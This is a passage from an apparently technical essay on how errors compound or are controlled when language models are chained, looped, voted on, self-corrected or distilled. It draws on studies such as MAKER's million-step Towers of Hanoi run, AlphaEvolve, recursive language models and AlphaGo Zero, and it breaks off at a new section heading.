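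Checking and retrying can help almost as much. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, a check catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the model redoes any step that fails. An accepted step is then right with probability 0.99/0.991, or about 99.9%, and 100 steps succeed 90.4% of the time. Besides the checks, this requires only about 1% more attempts. It works only if a retry is as likely to be right as the first attempt. A model that always makes the same mistake on the same input will keep failing the check, and a checker that makes that mistake too will accept the wrong step.

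Errors can also multiply. If each wrong claim leads to an average of 1.5 wrong claims in the next part's output, one error becomes about five after four hand-offs. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) gives an example from a chain of four agents: a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. The researcher reports that a company's cost of goods was $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst then calculates an 8.3% increase over the previous year. If the previous year's figure was right, costs fell by 4%. The analyst's arithmetic is correct, so checking it would not reveal the error. Each agent receives only the text from the agent before it, so the reviewer has no source document to check the $71.2 billion figure against.

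Within a single model's work, earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, cite earlier research that attributes part of the decline on long tasks to this effect. In their own tests, they also found that when GPT-5.2 got the first of eight puzzle steps right, it usually got the rest right too. When steps depend on each other in this way, multiplying their separate accuracies gives the wrong accuracy for the whole sequence.

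### Errors traced through real systems

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from the original mistake to the point where it became visible. The median distance was five recorded hand-offs, and the range was two to eight. Typically, an agent formed a wrong belief about the task and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. Of the 95 runs, 72 produced a wrong output and 23 produced no answer.

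The kind of mistake affected how far it travelled. In one collection of failed runs, fabricated facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread observations after 8.5, though there were only ten misread observations. The design of the system mattered too. In Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the mistake, but no agent used it. In CaptainAgent, agents made up facts in 39% of the failed runs, and in 20% the manager had given the group the wrong task at the start. Because all of these runs failed, they don't show how often agents repair a mistake and go on to succeed.

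In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors in their inputs and used the results to predict how errors would affect the final answer. They tested six arrangements of agents with three Qwen models. The predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that left out the individual agents. So to predict how a chain will behave, it helps to know how each part responds to wrong inputs, and not only how accurate it is on good ones.

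Tests on short chains can make a model look safer than it is, because an error on the last step has no later steps to affect. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found almost no loss from errors spreading when Llama 3.3 70B worked through four-step chains, but six of the model's seven errors were on the final step. In six-step chains, the measured loss was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

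At the other end of the chain, a mistake in the plan can affect everything that follows. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) measured how often the planning agent introduced an error. For GPT-4o, the rate was 11% on a coding test, 29% on a logic test and 40% on a set of exam questions. Chains without clear roles and checks did worse than a single competent model. Current models would probably plan better than GPT-4o, but errors in their plans would affect later steps in the same way.

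### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers faced a similar problem with early computers, whose relays and vacuum tubes failed at random. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build a reliable machine from such parts in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952 lectures, published 1956).

One of his basic components is the majority organ. It takes three signals, each either on or off, and outputs the value that at least two of them share. Suppose the three signals come from three copies of a circuit, each wrong with probability *η*, and the organ itself malfunctions with probability *ε* and outputs the opposite value. If all these failures are independent, the output is wrong with probability

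*ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)*

The expression in the second bracket is the chance that at least two of the three signals are wrong, which also appeared in Schapire's boosting theorem. If *η* is 5% and *ε* is 1%, the output is wrong only 1.7% of the time. Combining three such outputs in the same way lowers the error rate to 1.1%. The rate never falls below about 1%, because the last organ can always malfunction, but errors no longer build up from one stage to the next. If *ε* is above one sixth, however, each organ adds more error than it removes, and after enough stages the signal is no better than chance.

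This design needs three copies of everything that comes before each majority organ, so the machine triples in size with every stage. Von Neumann's more practical method, called multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. It also replaces each component with a row of identical components, each of which takes one wire from every incoming bundle. After each operation, a "restoring organ" shuffles the wires and passes them through majority organs in groups of three. If 10% of the wires in a bundle are wrong, and the organs malfunction 1% of the time, about 3.7% are wrong afterwards. A bundle's value is whatever signal most of its wires carry, so the machine makes a mistake only if a large share are wrong at once. The chance of this shrinks exponentially as the bundle grows.

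Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, summarise the result as showing that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero. The parts must still fail independently and exceed a minimum level of reliability. Whether the method can work for language models depends on the same two conditions.

### A million steps without an error

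*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same principle to the Towers of Hanoi. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks grew.

The system, called MAKER, makes a separate set of model calls for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and must return the next move and the resulting position. It receives nothing else from the earlier steps, so a long history can't degrade the output. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that doesn't produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

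For each move, MAKER keeps calling the model until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose there are only two candidate answers, the right one with probability *p* and a wrong one with probability 1 − *p*. If the right answer wins after *w* wrong votes, it must have *w* + *k* votes, and any particular sequence of such votes has probability *pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ*. If we turn every right vote in the sequence into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one, we get a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ*. The first is always (*p*/(1 − *p*))*ᵏ* times as likely as the second. The probability that the right answer wins is therefore

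*pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)*

At 99% accuracy, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99ᵏ to 1. The table shows the effect on the full puzzle.

| Required lead *k* | Chance of a wrong move | Success over 1,048,575 moves | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 0% | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

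Raising the required lead *k* from 3 votes to 4 takes about a third more calls and makes a task that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. Each additional vote in the required lead makes a wrong move 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times as long at the same risk of failure. The required lead therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

The voting must happen at each small step. If a single call had to produce 1,000 moves with 99% accuracy on each, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right, and a vote would need a huge number of calls to collect matching correct answers. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call.

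In the actual run, GPT-4.1-mini was more accurate than in the table, with an error rate of roughly one in 1,000 for answers of normal length. The run used *k* = 3, which by the formula gives a 95% chance of success if the error rate is below about 0.37%. The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

The formula assumes independent errors, but some steps were much harder for the model than others. MAKER discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because these often come from confused reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Repairing badly formatted answers instead of discarding them increased the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, to far more than independent errors would produce.

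One step still took 18 rounds of voting. Some calls misread which disk was on top of a peg and so chose an illegal move. In the examples Meyerson and colleagues print, two wrong answers contain the same illegal move but describe different resulting positions, so they count as separate candidates and split the votes for that move. The right answer eventually won, but one step where the same wrong answer was slightly more popular would have ruined a million-step run.

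### How much did people contribute?

The main objection to this experiment is that people did the hard part. Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into steps and gave the model a strategy that determines every move. Because they knew the right answer at each step, they could also measure the model's accuracy in advance and use it to choose *k*. They acknowledge that a short computer program also solves the puzzle.

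They reply that they wanted to study executing a plan separately from inventing one. Language models also proposed this strategy more often than any other when nobody supplied one. This answers part of the objection, since a model could have written the strategy. But Towers of Hanoi is a famous puzzle with well-known solutions, so it is weak evidence about problems that nobody has yet broken into simple steps.

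Meyerson and colleagues also ran a small test in which the system decomposed the problem itself. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and combine the answers, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this on the smaller problems. With enough votes, it multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% on six-digit numbers, better than a single agent in both cases. But multiplication is also a favourable case, because it splits neatly into smaller multiplications and additions.

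When a model splits a question into parts, the split itself can introduce errors. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator splits a question and a small model searches for each piece. For a question about an earl's paternal grandmother, a strong orchestrator produced a query for his father and then one for the father's mother. A weak orchestrator produced a query for the earl's mother, which sent the search down the wrong side of the family even though the small model made no mistake. Voting on the small model's answers would only have increased the system's confidence in the wrong person.

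Pushkin and Abbé tested step-by-step voting on a less regular puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Two blocks of *n* pieces, one red and one blue, face each other with an empty cell between them, and must swap places by sliding and jumping. The shortest solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 195 for *n* = 13. The model again received a strategy and handled one move per call. With o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the method failed beyond *n* = 11, which takes 143 moves.

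The difference was in how the errors were distributed. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. On those steps, it usually chose the right move but miscounted a long row of identical pieces when writing out the new position. It tended to make the same mistake each time, so extra votes couldn't help. Later calls couldn't repair it because they received only the resulting position.

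This also strengthens the objection about human help. The disks in the Towers of Hanoi test were numbered, which made them easy to track. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of the errors, but they didn't test this. If they are right, part of MAKER's success depended on how people wrote down the puzzle.

Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, restores some context to the difficult steps. It first asks the model for the next move several times and accepts a unanimous answer. If the answers differ, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and LEAD takes a vote on the next move these predictions imply. A model that fails when it starts at a hard step can often get through it when it starts a little earlier. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with *n* = 13, using about 7 million tokens per puzzle, compared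 with 1.5 million for simple voting. On the largest puzzles, the models were sometimes unanimously wrong, so the initial vote had to be increased to 70 answers.

The hard steps mostly differed between models, so a vote among several models might get past them more cheaply. The evidence supports a limited version of MAKER's claim. Voting can make a chain almost arbitrarily long if the right answer is the most likely one at every step, but a person or a model has to find steps that meet this condition.

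### When a better part makes the system worse

When one learned model depends on another, making a part more accurate isn't guaranteed to help the chain, unlike in the cases so far. Sculley, Holt and colleagues call this problem entanglement in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), and summarise it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns how much weight to give each input from how all its inputs behave together, so changing one input can change the best weights for the others.

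Suppose the company's retriever finds the right memo for 80% of questions. When it fails, it returns documents on other subjects, and the checker blocks 90% of the resulting answers. The company replaces this retriever with one that finds the right memo for 88% of questions. When the new one fails, it returns an outdated version of the memo, and the checker blocks only 25% of the resulting answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the writer always answers correctly from the right memo and that the checker never blocks a correct answer.

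| | Correct answers | Blocked answers | Wrong answers sent to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old retriever | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| New retriever | 88% | 3% | 9% |

The retriever is better by its own measure, and users get more correct answers, but they also get more than four times as many wrong ones as before. If a wrong answer does noticeably more harm than a correct one does good, the upgrade has made the system worse. Retraining the checker won't help if nothing in the old memo shows that it is out of date.

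Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call this a self-defeating improvement: a model gets better on its own test, but a model that uses its output gets worse, even after retraining. They split the error of the later model into three terms, which add up to the gap between its performance and the best possible. For the company's writer, these would be:

- Upstream error is what even an ideal writer would lose by working from this retriever's documents. It rises if the new retriever leaves out something the writer needs.
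- Approximation error is the additional loss because this type of writer can't make the best use of the documents. It rises if the new retriever returns complex tables that the writer is too simple to interpret.
- Estimation error is the loss that remains because training didn't find the best writer of this type. It rises if the writer could learn to read the tables but has too few examples.

An improvement is self-defeating if these terms rise by more in total than they fall.

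The errors of two upstream models may also cancel out. Suppose one model adds up the company's spending until the end of June, another adds up the rest of the year, and the writer reports the total. Both models place the cut-off a few days too early. The first leaves out some invoices and the second includes them, so the total is right. If an engineer corrects only the first model, the total includes those invoices twice. Retraining the writer can't fully solve this, because it receives only the two sums and the size of the overlap varies from year to year. Wu and colleagues call the resulting loss compatibility error. It can also rise when an improved model starts giving the same answers as another one, since the later model loses a source of independent information.

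Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in the kind of system a self-driving car might use. One model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the images from two cameras. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so software can convert the disparities into a three-dimensional map. Two other models use the map to detect cars and pedestrians.

They replaced the disparity model with one that had a lower average error, 1.21 instead of 1.28, and retrained the detectors. On a standard score out of 100, one type of car detector fell from 39.9 to 38.8 and another from 33.6 to 32.8. The new disparity model was better at close range but worse beyond 20 metres, where most of the cars were, so the upstream error, in the terms above, had probably increased.

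The pedestrian detection result was more surprising. One detector's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6 with the new disparity model, even though the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where that model was better. The detector had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the distant ones now looked noisier, which seems to have made it worse at recognising nearby ones too. When Wu and colleagues trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2, so its earlier training had kept it from benefiting from the better disparity estimates.

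The losses for cars were only about one point, and the new disparity model is an improvement only if we measure errors in disparity. The old model was trained to minimise errors in distance, which may be a better measure for a car. But a team that maintains one model in a large system often has to choose its own measure without knowing everything other teams will build on the model's output. Wu and colleagues suggest limiting how much a model's outputs can change between versions, for example by calibrating its confidence so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

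## Systems that feed on their own outputs while they run

A loop, unlike a simple chain, lets a model build on or correct its earlier work. Building on earlier work can let a system solve problems that the model can't solve in one pass, however well it was trained. Correction is less dependable because it requires a way to tell good work from bad.

### What intermediate steps add

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone makes 1,000 swaps, each between two of the cups. You can find the ball by following it from swap to swap. A transformer that has to answer immediately has a fixed number of layers in which to do this, however long the list of swaps is. If it can write down the ball's position after every swap, each step needs only the last position and the next swap.

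*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much such steps add. The paper studies feedback within a single call, which doesn't count as composition here, but a new call that receives the earlier text can continue in the same way. The results depend on how the number of steps grows with the input length, *n*.

| Intermediate steps | What transformers can solve | Meaning |
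|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | A circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve them for inputs of any length |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L | A computer can solve them with just enough working memory for a few counters |
| About *n* | At least all regular languages | A machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve them in one pass over the input |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P | A computer can solve them in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of *n* |

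A TC⁰ circuit can get wider as the input gets longer, but not deeper, and its components can compute majorities. About *n* steps are enough for the cup problem because it is a regular language. About *n*² steps are enough to tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific problem for which log *n* steps would help.

They proved the positive results by showing that a transformer can imitate a simple computer, one token per step. Each token records what the computer has just changed in its memory. To read a memory location, the transformer looks back for the latest token that changed it, so the text serves as the memory.

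The proof assumes a slightly idealised transformer. Its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, its attention spreads evenly over the best-matching tokens and ignores the current one, and it has a modified normalisation step. The limits in the table hold without the assumptions about attention and normalisation. The claim that transformers need intermediate steps for the cup problem also relies on the standard but unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up.

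### A language model with external memory

A model's context window limits how much text it can use as memory. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B can carry out any algorithm when it has an unlimited external memory, without any change to its parameters.

His proof uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape of symbols and follows a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other if its tape starts with the right description. Schuurmans chose one with two symbols and 15 states. One of its rules is that if the machine reads a 0 in state A, it leaves the 0 there, moves one place to the right and enters state B.

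In each cycle, a short program fetches the prompt for the current state, adds the symbol at the current position and calls the model. The model outputs the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, and the program stores them. Only 29 different prompts can occur, because one of the 15 states ignores the symbol. With randomness switched off, the model answered all 29 correctly, so it would follow the rules in a run of any length.

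The model does very little here, since a table with 29 rows could replace it. Schuurmans also had to word the prompts carefully, and he couldn't get the model to reliably follow "if-then-else" instructions. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that the result is weaker because it needs outside software to manage the memory, and that a language model can be universal without any external memory.

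Neither Schuurmans's result nor Merrill and Sabharwal's shows that a trained model will find the right steps for a problem. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that suitable parameters exist, but they point out that training may not find them. Schuurmans wrote the prompts himself. A laptop is also close to universal, but it can't solve a problem until somebody has written the program.

### Refinement loops

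A system can look for the right steps by trying some, testing the result and trying again. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call this a refinement loop and describe it as the main theme of that year's competition. The competition uses ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. Each puzzle shows a few examples of the rule, usually about three, and the system must apply it to a new grid. A typical loop works like this:

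1. The model proposes a program that might express the rule.
2. The harness runs the program on the example grids.
3. The harness gives the model the results, such as which examples failed and where the grids differed.
4. The model revises the program, and the loop repeats until every example is right or the budget runs out.

Each new attempt can use what the last one got wrong, which independent attempts can't do. The harness can detect errors without having the answer to the puzzle because it tests each program on the examples. But a program that follows the wrong rule can still pass. If the largest shape in every example is also the only red one, a program that moves the red shape will pass even when the real rule is to move the largest.

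A harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, which the competition's organisers verified. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues add that each harness they had seen worked in only one domain, and that the model must already know enough about that domain to propose useful programs.

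AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, refines a population of programs. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs. If the problem is to fit circles into a square, for example, the evaluator could reject arrangements with overlapping circles and score the others by the sum of the radii. A language model then changes some of the better programs, and the evaluator scores the new versions (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The best ones join the population, and the cycle repeats.

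According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve preserves variety among its programs with techniques such as islands, which are populations that evolve separately. If it kept only the best program, it could get stuck when no small change improved that program, even if a weaker one would eventually have led to something better.

The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve has found or improved algorithms in areas including data-centre scheduling, circuit design and code for matrix multiplication. Mathematicians have also used it to prove new limits on how well fast algorithms can approximate a version of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. The open-source system *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks,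 which suggests that the approach doesn't depend on Google's own system.

People still contribute a great deal, because the loop optimises whatever the evaluator measures. If the circle evaluator didn't check for overlaps, the best-scoring program might pile large circles on top of each other. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding constraints and rewards that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

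### Recursive language models

In a recursive language model, a model calls itself, or another model, on parts of its input. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes such a system for inputs too long for a context window. The harness stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the input's length, its opening text and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code to search or split the text, and the harness runs the code and returns shortened results.

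The code can also call a language model. To count the complaints among 10,000 customer messages, the model could write a loop that sends 100 messages to each sub-call and adds up the counts. The model doesn't have to write 100 separate requests or read all the messages itself, and the results stay in variables until it needs them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design with GPT-5, which has a context window of 272,000 tokens, and used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. One test consisted of questions about 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. Another, OOLONG, had about 131,000 tokens and required information from nearly every line. The third, OOLONG-Pairs, had only about 32,000 tokens but required information about nearly every pair of entries, and a text with 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs.

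| System | 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Input in a variable, no sub-calls | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
| One level of sub-calls | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
| Up to three levels | 92 | 58 | 76 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the documents because they didn't fit in its context window. Most of the improvement there came from keeping the text outside the window. A coding tool that read the documents from a file did slightly better, scoring 94. Sub-calls made more difference on the other two tests, where the system had to interpret every line and a keyword search wasn't enough. These two tests had only 50 and 20 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

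On OOLONG-Pairs, one level of sub-calls cost an average of $0.33 per question, compared with $0.16 for GPT-5 alone. Across the tests, a few runs in which an answer was hard to find cost far more than the typical run.

More levels didn't always help. With Qwen3-Coder, a second level lowered the OOLONG score from 48 to 26, although it raised the score on the documents from 44.7 to 68. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's frequent syntax errors. With one level, only the main model writes code, but with more levels the sub-calls write code too, and their errors spread to the calls above them.

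The same design can help with long reasoning problems. On a test of problems with many interdependent parts, it raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but the score on the mathematics questions fell from 26% to 5.6%. As with MAKER and the Towers of Hanoi, the system did better when people helped it find the steps. With hints from Zhang and colleagues on how to split up the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32%.

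*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a more abstract version. When the model makes a call, it pauses its current text and starts a new one that contains only the subproblem. When it finishes the subproblem, only the answer returns to the original text. This keeps each text short, but the model can't check the reasoning behind an answer it receives.

### Can models correct themselves?

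Refinement loops such as AlphaEvolve get their feedback from running code. It would be more convenient if a model could review its own answer and fix the mistakes. In 2023, several methods seemed to show that models could do this. But Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

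In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 75.8% of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. With up to two rounds of correction that stopped as soon as the answer was right, it reached 89.7%. But each question had five options, so guessing randomly among the remaining ones would have raised the score to about 88%. When the model itself had to decide whether to change its answer, its score fell to 38.1% after one round and 41.8% after two. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to look for problems made it more likely to choose another option.

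Stronger models lost less accuracy. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89% on school mathematics problems after two rounds of self-correction. Another earlier gain from self-correction disappeared when Huang and colleagues improved the first prompt. The task was to write text that included given words, and the original experiment had explained the requirements more fully in the feedback than in the first prompt. With full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after self-correction.

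Such a loop behaves like the chain in the previous section whose steps sometimes repair work and sometimes spoil it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if each round repairs a wrong answer with probability *b* and spoils a right one with probability *a*, accuracy moves towards *b/(a + b)*, so the loop helps only if accuracy starts below that level. A model with 95% accuracy gets 19 answers right for every one it gets wrong, so self-correction helps only if each round is more than 19 times as likely to repair a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one.

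Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, measured how often five newer models repaired and spoiled their answers. On difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 35% accuracy. It repaired about 20% of its wrong answers but spoiled about 38% of its right ones. By the formula, its accuracy should move towards 34%, and after one round of self-correction it was 34.5%.

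Satisfiability problems ask for a set of true and false values that meets a list of conditions. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the list. Claude Haiku's score on these problems rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. It corrected almost three quarters of its wrong answers and kept all of its right ones. All five models improved on this test, and none changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong.

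Within a varied set of reasoning tasks, self-correction also tended to help more on tasks whose answers were easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. This figure is only indicative, because language models rated how easy the answers were to check. Stav and colleagues also didn't test whether using the same amount of computation for new attempts would have helped as much.

Other recent results are more favourable to self-correction than those from 2023. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that many models, including some without special training for long reasoning, corrected the errors as they continued. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding a stage of self-criticism to a refinement loop raised the score of a very small Qwen model from 55.6% to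 58% on a set of mathematics problems.

Further rounds usually achieve less. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that models rarely abandoned a wrong choice on multiple-choice questions. When they wrote free-form answers, early changes often helped, but later ones were mostly harmful as the models drifted from the question. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that stronger models may have more trouble correcting their remaining mistakes. It classified 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation slips, which a second look can often fix, compared with 22% of a DeepSeek model's errors. The DeepSeek model more often set up the problem wrongly.

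Models can also learn during training to refine their own answers. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters that learned to improve its answer over up to 16 steps. It scored 45% on the first version of the ARC puzzles and 8% on the second.

### When a loop improves, stalls or drifts

Whether a loop improves depends mainly on how much more often its feedback approves right answers than wrong ones. Suppose the company's writer gets 70% of its drafts right. Each time the checker rejects a draft, the writer writes a new one with the same chance of success, and the loop ends when the checker accepts one.

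| Right drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 80% | 64% |

The odds that a draft is right start at 7 to 3. The loop multiplies these odds by the ratio of the first column to the second. This ratio is 4.75 in the first row, so the loop helps a lot. It is 1 in the second row, so the checker's decisions are no better than chance and the loop doesn't improve the answers. It is below 1 in the third row, so the loop makes the answers worse.

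A model that reviews its own drafts can accept many wrong ones when its reviewing errors are correlated with its writing errors. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer. Software tests and proof checkers don't share the model's misunderstandings. On satisfiability problems, the check is simple enough that the model can do it reliably. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found that almost every new system it covered used an external signal such as a test, a search or a solver.

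A feedback loop stalls if the model doesn't act on the feedback, even when the feedback is accurate. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites an experiment in which models often kept their wrong answers despite specific criticism based on the correct solution. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) reports an extreme case in models that locate objects in images by drawing a box around them. When the researchers drew the correct box on the image, the overlap between the model's box and the correct one rose only from 0.63 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

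A loop can also improve at first and then get worse. Suppose that 60 out of 100 answers are right, 20 are wrong but repairable, and 20 are beyond the model's ability. Each round repairs half of the remaining repairable answers and permanently spoils 5% of the right ones. The number of right answers goes from 60 to 67, 69, 68, 66 and then 63, because the repairable answers run out while each round keeps spoiling right ones. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) describes this pattern in loops where both the checker and the repairer make mistakes, and treats deciding when to stop as a separate problem.

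A system with a reliable score can avoid this decline by keeping its best answer and replacing it only when a new one scores higher. AlphaEvolve similarly keeps a population of programs, so a bad revision doesn't erase a good one. This protection fails if the evaluator is flawed. For example, if an evaluator for packing circles ignores overlaps, the system will replace a valid arrangement with an invalid one that scores higher.

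## Models trained on the outputs of other models

Training a model on another model's outputs changes its parameters, which the loops in the previous section leave unchanged. Developers use this training to copy abilities from one model to another, and sometimes to make a model better than its predecessor. But it can also lose information in every generation, or pass on traits that nobody meant to copy.

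### Distillation

In distillation, one model, the student, trains to imitate another, the teacher. The student is often smaller and needs less compute to run. For example, if the teacher is a language model and the text so far is "The meeting is on", it might give "Monday" a probability of 60%, "Tuesday" 30% and "Friday" 10%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compare two ways to pass this on. With hard labels, the teacher writes some text, and the student trains to make the words in it more likely. One sample might contain only "Monday", so the student needs many samples to learn the 60–30–10 split. With soft labels, the student gets all the probabilities at once. Training then reduces a measure of the difference between the two models' predictions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

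*Σ p(w) log[p(w)/q(w)]*

Here *p(w)* is the teacher's probability for the word *w*, *q(w)* is the student's, and the sum runs over all words. The result is zero only if the two models give every word the same probability. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position, so the student gets corrections on the kind of text it produces.

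A student model that imitated its teacher perfectly would only equal it. For each model to surpass the last, something has to improve the outputs before the next model trains on them.

### Expert iteration

In some games, search can provide this improvement. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration, in which a neural network learns to imitate a search program that the network guides. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that search can find a strong move in one position but learns nothing that applies to other positions, while a network can generalise. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to imitate. Iterated amplification, a proposal for training advanced AI, uses a similar cycle with a team of model copies in place of the search.

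AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that beat its predecessor by 100 games to none, works this way. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, *p*, and an estimate of who will win, *v*. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the following cycle:

1. To choose a move, the program simulates many continuations. At each position it follows the move with the highest *Q + U*. *Q* is the average value of the positions that the move has led to so far. *U* is proportional to *p*/(1 + *N*), where *N* is the number of earlier visits, so it favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried.
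2. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path.
3. After the simulations, the program chooses a move, favouring those with the most visits.
4. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules of Go. The network then trains to match the search's move probabilities and to predict the winner.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the positions that follow it turn out well, so the search runs 1,100 of its 1,600 simulations through that move. In the simplest version, the search's probability for the move is its share of the simulations, 69%, and training moves the network's 10% towards that figure. Training minimises (*z* − *v*)² − *Σ π* log *p*, plus a small penalty on large parameters, where *π* stands for the search's probabilities and *z* for the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss).

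After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero had the following Elo ratings, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

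The gap between the network alone and the full program is 2,130 Elo points, which implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000, a rate too low to verify by playing. The full program uses more computation, because its search calls the network many times per move. Still, the network alone nearly matched AlphaGo Fan, which used search and 176 graphics processors. Training had apparently taught the network much of what the earlier program had needed search to find.

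### Where new information enters

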